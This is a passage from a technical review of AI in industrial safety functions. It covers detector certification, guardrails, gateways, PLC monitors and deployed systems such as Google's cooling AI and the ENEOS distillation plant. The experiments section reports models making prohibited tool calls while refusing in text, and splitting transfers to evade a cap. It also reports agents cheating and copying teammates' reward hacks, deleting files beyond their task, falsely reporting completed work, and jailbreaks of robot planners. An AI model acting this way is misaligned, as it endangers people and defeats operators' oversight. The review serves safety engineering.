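KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, notes that the machinery change was proposed at short notice and remained in dispute for a long time. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, put the trade union case against it. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver cannot find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because there is no record that would show it.

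Manufacturers may show conformity with the Machinery Regulation by following AI standards or common specifications written for the AI Act, until the EU has some for the Machinery Regulation itself. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, and that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

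The existing requirements would address only part of the forklift complaint. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data about their decisions and keep it for a year. But these records are only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority asks. The provision does not give the driver or the union's safety representative a right to see them.

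### The dispute over AI inside the safety function

The main argument for keeping AI out of safety functions is that nobody can fully specify what it should do. An engineer can test a float switch against a written requirement, such as "open the contact at 95 percent". But nobody can write a requirement that describes every way a person can look to a camera, so the case for using a trained detector to spot people depends heavily on statistical testing.

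Testing a detector can take millions of hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Running the detector for about 3/L hours without a dangerous failure therefore shows with 95 percent confidence that λ is below a limit of L failures per hour. At performance level d, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the test takes about 3 million hours, which is 342 years for one machine or nearly three and a half years for 100. After retraining the network, developers would have to restart the test unless they could show that the earlier results still applied. TR 5469 adds that such statistics hold only if the test data are similar enough to the conditions of use.

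Others argue for allowing AI in safety functions because conventional sensors can miss people. A light curtain detects whatever interrupts its beams, and a laser scanner sweeping at ankle height may detect nothing if a pallet hides a worker's legs. A trained detector could recognise the same worker from a helmet and one shoulder. On this view, certifying AI for the safety function would be better than banning it and relying on a driver to see the worker. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system intended to surpass light barriers and to distinguish people from other objects. In its white paper, the institute accepts that technical and legal obstacles still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments.

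It is harder to show that only learned perception can detect a partly hidden person. A second scanner at shoulder height or a pressure mat on the floor might detect the worker behind the pallet. The case for AI is stronger on moving vehicles, because nobody can fit sensors everywhere they go.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the AI may only add a stop or may also cancel one. Suppose a trained detector can stop the forklift but cannot overrule the scanner. If the detector misses someone, the scanner still works as before, and the AI has only added protection. This resembles TR 5469's Level C, provided that the plant does not count the detector toward the risk reduction it needs and the driver does not become less careful because of it.

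However, AI often appeals to buyers because it can cancel unnecessary stops. In *Enhanced driving safety with AI camera for person detection*, the sensor maker ifm promises far fewer false alarms because its system can tell a person from a pile of earth. If a vehicle keeps moving because the AI has identified an obstacle as earth, a wrong identification can kill someone. An AI that can cancel a stop is therefore part of the safety function and needs the full evidence required of one.

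At least one maker has obtained a certificate for an AI sensor. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the company's AI camera sensor, which stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone, met SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of the general functional safety standard. Invanta calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind in the world. SIL 1 is the lowest of the standard's four levels. The default for a protective stop in a robot cell is SIL 2 or performance level d, so a designer who followed that default could not rely on a SIL 1 sensor alone.

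A sensor can reach the higher level without distinguishing people from objects. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (June 2026) rates an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair as SIL 2 capable and at performance level d. The sensor is certified to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone. An assessor can test this with objects of known dimensions, but the sensor will also stop the machine for other large objects, such as a box.

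Neither kind of sensor helps much while boxes hide a person completely. Suppose a forklift needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 3 metres per second it travels 2.1 metres before it stops, so it will hit anyone who steps out closer than that, even if the detector works perfectly. At 1 metre per second it stops within 0.4 metres. A speed limit beside tall stacks, enforced by the forklift's own controller, would protect that person without any AI.

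## Experiments on checks in the model, the agent software, the gateway and the controller

A speed limit in a forklift's controller works the same way whatever the AI decides. Checks in the gateway, the agent software or the model depend on more things working correctly, and researchers have begun to measure how often these checks fail. Most experiments have been on the model and the agent software, which are easy to test without machinery.

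### Refusing in words while making the call

A language model that controls equipment produces text for people to read and tool calls for software to carry out. Developers have trained and tested models' refusals mainly in the text.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether refusal carries over to tool calls. (A different study, on timing gaps in AI agents, has nearly the same title.) Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received requests for prohibited actions in six fields, from pharmaceuticals to computer infrastructure. The tools were mock-ups that returned invented data, and a program with fixed rules decided whether each call was prohibited. The experiment had 17,420 usable runs.

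Every model sometimes made the prohibited call and then refused in its final text, in 1 to 28 percent of runs depending on the model and the prompt. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had already made the prohibited call in 211 of them, so a supervisor who read only that text would have counted those 211 runs as safe.

In some of these cases, the model may have fetched patient records, recognised the problem and withheld them from its answer, which would at least limit the damage. But when the model opens the inlet valve, the tank is already filling by the time the refusal appears.

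The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The table shows the share of runs in which each model made no prohibited call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt stressing safety | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
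| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Safety instructions made every model safer, but in 219 runs with those instructions, the model wrote a refusal and also made a prohibited call. Encouraging tool use made five models less safe, but it made DeepSeek safer because DeepSeek then made fewer calls of any kind. A plant that tuned its prompt on one model could get the opposite effect after switching to another.

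Claude called no tool in 74 percent of the neutral runs, and Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of its lead to this. When they counted only runs with at least one tool call, all six models stayed within the rules 11 to 24 percent of the time. Their reading is disputable because calling no tool is also the right response to a prohibited request. To settle the question, one would need to know how often Claude also left legitimate work undone.

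In one of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning text that a request was an attempt at manipulation, then justified using the tools anyway by saying that they had their own access controls. Blocking rules were active in that run and stopped the calls, which would otherwise have gone through. A model may therefore refuse less when it assumes that a gateway will check its calls.

Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that models choose their words and their tool calls by partly separate processes, but behaviour alone cannot prove it. A later paper, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), gives the idea some support. It found that when tools are present, models still hold much of the information that a request is harmful but apply a different threshold for refusing. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone asks the model to use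 it.

More training on written refusals may not help. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced the mismatch between what models write and the calls they make in models with downloadable weights, then fine-tuned models on plain-text refusals. Two of them, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, stopped calling the tool for harmless requests too.

### Splitting a forbidden action in two

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older models in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. Each model received the same prompts with and without a working transfer tool.

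Without the tool, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules, and Mistral 7B did so for at most 18 percent of prompts of any type. With the tool, Llama broke the rules in 63 percent of ordinary requests and in 85 percent of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's figures were 0 and 76 percent. The researchers wrote the prompts to put pressure on the rules, but did not try to trick the models.

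In the worked example, a user asks for a transfer of $2,000, which exceeds the limit. Without the tool, the model points out the limit and refuses. With the tool, it makes two transfers of $1,000. An agent at the mixing tank could get around a rule that no command may add more than 10 percent of the tank's volume in the same way, by splitting a larger addition into two commands. A gateway would pass both commands unless it kept a running total, as the code in *Narrow and Deep* does.

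Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking bad actions hides how often a model attempts them. In one category, Llama attempted violations in 82 percent of cases when the software blocked them, but completed them in only 41 percent when the software allowed them. These figures do not support the argument well, because they come from separate runs and nothing was blocking violations in the second set, so the gap must have some other cause. The advice to log attempts as well as outcomes is still sound, because an agent that tries to overfill the tank every day is a problem even if the PLC blocks every attempt.

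### When the model is replaced

A plant may test a model's refusals carefully, then lose the benefit when the supplier retires the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives an idea of how much could change. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 percent. Cheating includes crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent told to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent told to make room in a tank could cause a similar accident by draining it into a vessel already in use.

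A customer could see much of this variation among models from a single supplier. In Gray Swan results dated six days apart, Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a cheating rate of 18.6 percent, more than twice that of Gemini 4 Neon. If a plant had estimated how often an agent using one of these models would place demands on its safety system, it would need a new estimate for the other.

Models differed less in other tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 475 runs per model. Three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 percent of runs, and these differences are small enough to be chance. Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1 percent. Replacing one model with another does not always change behaviour much, but a plant can't know in advance whether it will.

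Instructions in the prompt can reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Four models cheated more when told not to, but overall, cheating fell from 33.0 percent of runs to 8.5 percent under the sternest prompt. That is a reduction by a factor of about 4, less than the factor of 10 that an analyst may credit to an ordinary control system.

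An agent's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94 percent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent for the others.

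The result did not involve machine commands, but it matters for a plant where several agents share a log. If a gateway refuses one agent's workaround and the log shows the workaround, other agents may try it too. Their bad commands would then arrive together, which contradicts the assumption that each is a separate event. The gateway can record refusals in a place that engineers can read but agents cannot.

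### A second model that never reads the request

Because a model's own refusals vary so much, some designs put a separate check in the agent software. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, the most thoroughly tested of these designs. A language model first writes constraints, and an ordinary program then enforces them.

Before the robot starts, a designer gives the second model a list of the robot's possible actions and general rules to apply. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot is operating, the second model also receives the robot's map, which lists places, objects and the connections between them. The second model never receives the user's request, so a cleverly worded request cannot influence it directly.

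The second model reasons step by step about how each rule applies to the current map. It writes the results in linear temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. If φ₁ to φₙ are the constraints from n rules, the plan must satisfy all of them at once:

φ<sub>safe</sub> = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Suppose someone adapted this to the mixing tank, and the map recorded that the tank last held a cleaning chemical. The second model might write

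¬open(inlet) U rinse(tank)

The formula means that the inlet must stay closed until the tank has been rinsed. The program turns the formula into a small state machine that starts in a "waiting" state. A "rinse" step moves it to "satisfied", and an "open" step before any rinse moves it to "violated", which it cannot leave. The program then runs the agent's plan through the state machine one step at a time. "Rinse, then open" ends in "satisfied" and passes, while "open, then rinse" ends in "violated" and fails.

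Ravichandran and colleagues describe the program as following the original plan as closely as safety permits. Their printed algorithm is cruder because it returns the plan unchanged if it passes and otherwise replaces it with the safety constraints. When it does replace the plan, the robot stays safe but may not finish the job.

The main experiment used 70 prompts and a planner based on GPT-4o. The prompts asked for seven kinds of dangerous behaviour, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit. The researchers tried each prompt in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per method of attack.

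Relying on its own refusals, the planner complied with direct requests for dangerous behaviour in only 1.3 percent of trials. Under the strongest attack prepared in advance, it complied in 92.3 percent, which RoboGuard cut to 2.3 percent. When attackers could study RoboGuard's internal state and adapt, 5.2 percent of the dangerous plans got through.

A trial on a real wheeled robot gave similar results. All 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard, and none did with it. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that false rejections are rare. A guardrail that wrongly blocked one safe task in ten would still have a 35 percent chance of allowing all ten.

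### What RoboGuard's guarantee covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always returns a plan that is "safe" in the sense that it satisfies φ<sub>safe</sub>, whatever the first model proposes. But if the second model doesn't identify the cleaning chemical as dangerous, it writes no constraint about rinsing. The plan "open, then rinse" then passes and the batch is contaminated, even though the theorem still holds.

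According to the paper, this accounts for the dangerous plans that got through. The second model missed complicated constraints about order and time, and subtle facts about objects, such as that a hammer can be a weapon. Small changes to its settings also let more dangerous plans through. In one group of environments, 4.3 percent of dangerous plans succeeded. This rose to 12.8 percent without step-by-step reasoning and to 25.7 percent when the model's answers were also made more random, although the theorem held in all three cases.

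The planner and the second model both used GPT-4o, so they probably lacked the same facts. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a different model might be better for the second stage, though the experiments did not test this.

The guarantee also depends on the robot's map. In one trial, someone told the real robot to find a person and collide with them. No person was on the map yet, so the second model wrote no constraint and the robot set off to explore. RoboGuard produced the constraint once the robot detected a person and added them to the map. It would not have protected a person the camera missed.

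Hiding the request from the second model blocks manipulation through the conversation, but it also withholds any useful information the conversation contains. In the example of the unrinsed tank, the operator mentioned the problem only in the chat, so the second model could take it into account only if someone recorded it on the map.

Each check uses one call to the second model and about 4,300 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Ravichandran and colleagues consider this light enough to run while the robot works. That may be true for choosing where to drive next but not for stopping a moving arm.

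### Fixed rules and repeated attempts

An engineer who knows the danger can write the constraint directly, without using a second model. AgentSpec is a small language for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an action to enforce. For the tank, the rule would trigger on any call that writes to the inlet valve, check whether the level is 90 percent or more, and block the call if it is. Cartagena and Teixeira report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe actions in its own tests. Its rules are easy to read and test, but they don't protect against a danger that no one thought of beforehand, such as an unrinsed tank.

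A check can also send a rejected proposal back to the model with an explanation. Vyas and Mercangöz, who also ran the heater experiment, tested this on an abstract planning task. A model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a network of permitted steps. After each invalid route, the software reported the error and asked again, up to five times.

GPT-4o and its smaller version always found a valid route within the five retries. A small Llama model with about 3 billion parameters succeeded in 30 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the network. Retrying helps only if the model uses the explanation of why its route was rejected. On the largest networks, retries raised the Llama model's success rate only from 25 to 30 percent, because it usually proposed a route that the software had already rejected.

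On the heater rig, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds, compared with an average of 12 seconds in simulation. The heaters stayed on during each decision, so the temperatures no longer matched the ones in the model's instructions. The mismatch led to more rejections, which caused more delay. The models' physics was also poor. In one comparison, a predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. A check that relied on such a prediction could reject good commands and pass bad ones.

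The system's behavior after the retries run out matters most for safety. The experiments left out the general design's fallback policy and human operator. If no proposal had passed, the software kept the last proposed route in the planning task and applied the best available command to the heaters. Doing the same at the mixing tank would make a check that should fail closed fail open after five refusals.

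### Pass-or-fail gates in ADMITBench

Misra and colleagues designed ADMITBench to evaluate proposals offline, but its order of checks could also serve as a template for agent software. A proposal must pass five gates, T0 to T4. The last column gives examples for the mixing tank.

| Gate | What the proposal must show | A request to open the inlet that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | A complete, valid record | It names a valve that the plant does not have |
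| T1 | Evidence that is available, current and consistent | It cites an hour-old level |
| T2 | Enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action, or a handover to someone else | It overlooks a second pipe that is also filling the tank |
| T3 | Authority, correct procedure and a way to recover | The agent has permission only to advise |
| T4 | Acceptable physical consequences over a set period | A simulation shows the tank overflowing |

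Fixed rules and simulations decide all five, with no language model as judge. A failure at any gate makes the proposal ineligible. Eligible proposals then get a weighted average score, in which the quality of the action under T3 counts for 20 percent. Without the gates, an agent that had no authority to act could still score 80 percent, with no marks for T3 and full marks elsewhere.

The plant's engineers set the period that the simulation in T4 covers, and the agent cannot shorten it. If the level starts at 50 percent and rises one percentage point every 20 seconds, a ten-minute simulation ends at 80 percent and detects no problem, because the overflow happens only after nearly 17 minutes.

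ADMITBench also counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper answers, so a cautious agent is not marked down for asking a person. But the August 2026 release is a framework with no results for any model. It covers one cooled reactor and one distillation column, both written by the same project, and Misra and colleagues say these two do not show how well it would work elsewhere.

### What is known about gateways

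Measured tests of an industrial gateway with an AI as its client are hard to find. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment with rules placed between the models and their tools is a rough substitute. They ran every scenario with no rules, with rules that only logged violations, and with rules that blocked them.

Blocking did not measurably reduce how often the models attempted prohibited commands. The rate differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between runs with no rules and runs with blocking, and the study was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Plant operators should therefore assume that an agent behind a gateway will keep attempting prohibited commands at the same rate, and that all of them will reach the PLC if the gateway fails.

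In preliminary observations, some models also tried again with other tools when the rules blocked a task, or reported that they had completed it. The agent in *Narrow and Deep* similarly reported changes it had never made.

On harmless tasks, the agents triggered the rules 147 times in 3,887 runs, or 3.8 percent. The rate was zero for Claude and 14.2 percent for DeepSeek. It was about 2 percent under the neutral prompt and nearly 8 percent when the prompt encouraged tool use. The rules were identical throughout, so a plant has to measure a gateway's false rejection rate with its own agent and prompt rather than take it from a data sheet. It also has to repeat the measurement whenever the agent or prompt changes.

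Some of these rejections were correct. When asked to check one setting, DeepSeek read it and then requested the entire configuration, including passwords. Blocking the second request would have been right, even though it would have interfered with a harmless task.

*Narrow and Deep* used real equipment, so its tests were closer to the conditions in a plant, but its 14 live runs are too few to show how often a checking program would miss a dangerous command.

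### Monitors at the controller

Ruggero Lanotte, Massimo Merro and Andrei Munteanu studied how to protect a plant from PLCs that malware has altered. Their method automatically derives a monitor from a formal description of correct behaviour. The monitor passes correct actions, suppresses or corrects wrong ones, and acts in the PLC's place if the PLC fails to act. They tested it on a case study of a water treatment system with malware in its controllers.

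The same kind of monitor could protect the tank from a PLC program that an AI wrote badly. If the program omitted the line about the level, the monitor would still close the inlet at the limit. As with RoboGuard, the monitor enforces only what was specified. If the specification set the limit too high, at 96 percent, the monitor would be mathematically guaranteed to enforce that limit, and the tank could fill to 96 percent.

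The camera check for robots by Huang and colleagues, whose response times appeared earlier, adds redundant hardware. Two identical computer boards each look for people and can each stop the robot. They exchange regular "heartbeat" signals and measure each other's voltages. The researchers then caused faults on purpose:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Neural processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
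| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

The sensor fault takes so long to detect because the designers chose a two-second threshold to keep the robot from stopping for brief glitches. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the other board has to provide protection. The robot also depends on one board during a 40-second restart, and a second fault in that time could leave it with no working board.

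Two boards protect against broken hardware better than against camera software that fails to recognise a person. If both run the same neural network on similar images, both will probably miss the same person. Huang and colleagues measured the speed of this check in detail but do not report how often it misses people or stops falsely. They did measure accuracy on two more ambitious tasks. The average scores were 0.68 for recognising unusual objects and 0.75 for recognising unusual behaviour, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

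The safety formula deserves as much attention as the hardware, because a language model helped to derive it from the text of a standard. It requires the distance between person and robot to be at least

v<sub>max</sub> × T<sub>stop</sub> + d<sub>offset</sub>

Here v<sub>max</sub> is the highest speed at which the person and the robot approach each other, and T<sub>stop</sub> is the delay before the stop signal. The offset is, for example, 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is approaching at 1 metre per second. The stop signal comes after 0.058 seconds, and the robot then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds, travelling 0.15 metres. The formula gives 2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.38 metres.

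But the person keeps walking while the robot brakes, covering another 0.48 metres. Together they need 2.6 × 0.058 + 0.15 + 0.48 = 0.78 metres, about twice as much. The formula has no separate term for the person's movement during braking, unlike the one for collaborative robots. The paper requires engineering verification of the model's output. That review has to catch this kind of error, or both boards will enforce the same wrong distance.

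### The comparison nobody has made

The results for the different checks are hard to set against one another:

| Check | Dangerous actions that got past it | Harmless actions it blocked | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a safety prompt (Cartagena and Teixeira) | 5–62% of runs, depending on the model | No figure | A longer prompt |
| Blocking rules (same study) | No independent figure, because the same rules defined what was prohibited | 3.8% of harmless tasks triggered them | A few comparisons per call |
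| RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues) | 2.3%, or 5.2% in the hardest test | None in the safe tasks tested | One model call |
| Validate and retry (Vyas and Mercangöz) | Invalid routes: 0% with GPT-4o, 5–70% with a small Llama model | No figure | 34 s on average on the heater rig |
| Redundant camera check (Huang and colleagues) | No figure for missed people | No figure | Up to 58 ms measured |

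One study counted attempts to reach protected data, while the other counted dangerous robot plans. They also used different attacks, so the results don't show that RoboGuard is ten times better than a safety prompt. The false rejections are just as hard to compare because the harmless tasks differed.

Most of the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026. RoboGuard's tests used GPT-4o, and Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Gray Swan's figures suggest that the best current models would behave better, but they also show that a recent model can behave badly. Few of the tests involved real machinery, and none took place in a working process plant, where valves wear, sensors stick and technicians are often in a hurry.

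Almost nobody has tested the same hazard against the model, the agent software, the gateway, the PLC and the interlock in turn, and recorded which commands got past each. Ravichandran and colleagues come closest to comparing layers, because they gave the same requests to a planner with and without a guardrail. Taukoor and colleagues gave the same written cases to language models and a rule program, but did not use a machine.

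A water tank on a laboratory bench would be enough for that. If two of its checks failed together as often as the correlated reviewers in the earlier example, about 55 of 1,000 dangerous commands would get past both, instead of the 10 expected if the checks failed independently. A single test could detect a difference that large and replace the assumed figures for shared failures with measured ones.

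## Deployed systems in which AI commands pass through other checks

Until someone runs such a bench test, the nearest evidence comes from AI systems already running real machines. A data centre, a chemical plant, a car, a fighter aircraft, a Mars rover and a factory robot have all acted on commands from AI, and in each case something other than the AI could stop or change those commands. Their owners have published energy savings, hours of operation and distances driven, but far less about how often a check stopped or changed a command.

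### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let the AI issue commands directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new system. Every five minutes, an AI in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and energy use. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence, checks the rest against safety constraints that the operators wrote, and sends the best ones to the data centre. The local control system checks those actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

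In the terms of the mixing tank example, one list is in the agent software and the other is at or near the controller. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the same people wrote both lists, so both could contain the same mistake.

Other safeguards apply after a command has passed. Software monitors the plant continuously, and if the AI violates a constraint, control moves gradually to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the cooling then runs on the site's ordinary rules. Switching the AI off loses the data centre only some of its energy savings.

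The energy savings grew from 12 to about 30 percent in nine months, measured against the site's historical energy use per unit of cooling. Google had confined the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings.

An AI that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day at a single site, or nearly 79,000 in nine months. Gamble and Gao do not report how many of these the local system rejected, how often control moved to the neutral state, or how often operators left AI mode. The cooling results cannot fill this gap, because the data centre would have stayed just as cool if the local system had rejected a hundred commands a day. Zero rejections would mean either that the AI was very good or that the local limits were too loose to matter.

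Google's early results are still the industry's best-known benchmark, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The system that Gamble and Gao describe predicts the effects of possible actions and picks the best, which could equally be predictive control.

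*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives firmer evidence from a later project, which saved about 9 and 13 percent in live tests at two sites. According to the survey, these were A/B tests, which alternate between the AI and the usual controls. The sites were a university's cooling plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

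The survey also distinguishes limits on actions from limits on future readings. Removing the forbidden actions guarantees in advance that the AI will keep to a limit on its actions, such as the lowest water temperature it may request. Enforcing a limit on a future reading, such as the clinic's temperature in half an hour, depends on a prediction, so something has to keep checking the clinic's thermometer.

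### Two valves on a distillation column

An AI directly sets valve positions at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that ENEOS Materials now owns. The plant distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional automation could not keep the liquid level in one column steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa, which makes control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning program on a simulator of the plant to take over the job.

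The companies gave the AI control of the valves in steps. Yokogawa (2022) describes testing it against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then against live data. For six months the AI only proposed valve settings, which operators reviewed and typed in if they agreed. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it controlled the valves itself for 840 hours.

The AI's commands went through the plant's ordinary control system, CENTUM VP. The plant kept its interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and the companies planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned. Rule-based limits also constrained the AI, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety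 barrier".

Some of these protections are more separate from the AI than others. Yokogawa describes interlocking functions as part of CENTUM VP, which also carries the AI's valve commands, so a fault in that system could affect both a command and some of the interlocks. Yokogawa defines an interlock as something that prevents start-up until certain conditions hold, which is narrower than a device that cuts the valve's power whatever the software commands. The emergency shutdown equipment gives stronger protection if it has its own sensors and valves, but Yokogawa does not say whether it does.

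Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI after almost a year of testing. The AI had handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and had used 40 percent less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level. By 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Sakura.

ENEOS is unusual in having published how often people intervened. Nobody took manual control during the 840 hours. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below one per 280 hours, or about 31 a year. Four years without a takeover would lower that limit to about one every 16 months. ENEOS has not published how often the rule-based limits changed a command, or how often an alarm or interlock acted.

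The count of zero takeovers also leaves out some doubts in the control room. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run continued, so the AI presumably was not doing anything dangerous.

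The record may also cover more than one version of the model. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa described it as a success that the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The later account describes a new version that began operation in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but if they are the same one, the 840 hours and the following year are evidence about different versions.

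The staff say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for these valves meant an operator adjusting them every 15 minutes because the older automation could not do the job. After four years, fewer operators will have had recent practice. Yokkaichi relies on a person as the fallback for this part of the process, while the data centre has an automatic fallback for the whole task.

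Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had since extended the method to several coordinated AI agents, which directly control a unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents on a simulator and connected them to CENTUM VP to use the plant's existing safety functions. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reported that, in early results, the unit used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 percent less electricity. Operators also intervened much less often, but the companies gave no number. This could mean that the process was steadier or that operators had grown used to leaving the AI alone.

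In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). A plant that runs such an AI on the same controller as its level limits will depend more on its separate safety system.

### Two driving stacks in one car

A person has much less time to take over from the software in a car than in a distillation column. The Mercedes-Benz CLA with NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which the companies presented in January 2026, therefore carries two complete sets of driving software, or stacks. One is an end-to-end AI that learned to turn sensor data into a path for the car. The other is conventional, with separate programs for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a route around them. The system can steer, brake and accelerate in city traffic, but it only assists the driver, who must keep watching the road and can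 override either stack with the steering wheel or the brake.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the launch that a policy and safety evaluator lets the AI drive when it has enough confidence that the AI can handle the situation, and otherwise hands control to the conventional stack. This resembles Simplex, but the public description omits the threshold for switching, the time a handover takes, and the states from which the conventional stack can still avoid a crash, all of which a Simplex proof would need.

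How well this check works depends largely on how the evaluator judges confidence. TR 5469 warns that the AI's own estimate would be unreliable. Comparing the AI's path with obstacles that the conventional stack has detected could catch some errors, but not those caused by cameras that both stacks share. NVIDIA did not publish how often the evaluator changes stacks or how often the stacks disagree.

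Tesla relies mainly on one learned stack. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, explained why in October 2025. Handwritten rules work poorly for small trade-offs, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or move briefly into an empty oncoming lane. Splitting the work among separate programs also loses information. For example, a perception program may report that an animal is near the road but not whether it seems about to cross. A single network avoids that loss and takes a predictable time to run.

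These are good reasons for letting a learned stack choose the path, but weaker reasons for leaving out a separate check, which doesn't have to settle the question of the puddle and only has to detect that the chosen path leads into something solid. A harder objection to answer is that a less perceptive check will sometimes brake for a shadow or a plastic bag, and a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Makers then have a motive to weaken the check or switch it off, as Uber did with the factory-fitted emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

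In Tesla's customer cars, the supervising driver remains the main independent check. A driverless car lacks that check, so the case for a separate stack is stronger.

### An aircraft with a way back to its pilot

The X-62A, the modified F-16 mentioned earlier, was built to imitate other aircraft, so its engineers already needed a way to test flight software they did not fully trust. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, machine-learning agents flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The agents chose the manoeuvres, while the aircraft's own software monitored limits such as speed and structural load and could return the aircraft from the experimental controls to its standard ones. Safety pilots on board could do the same with a switch.

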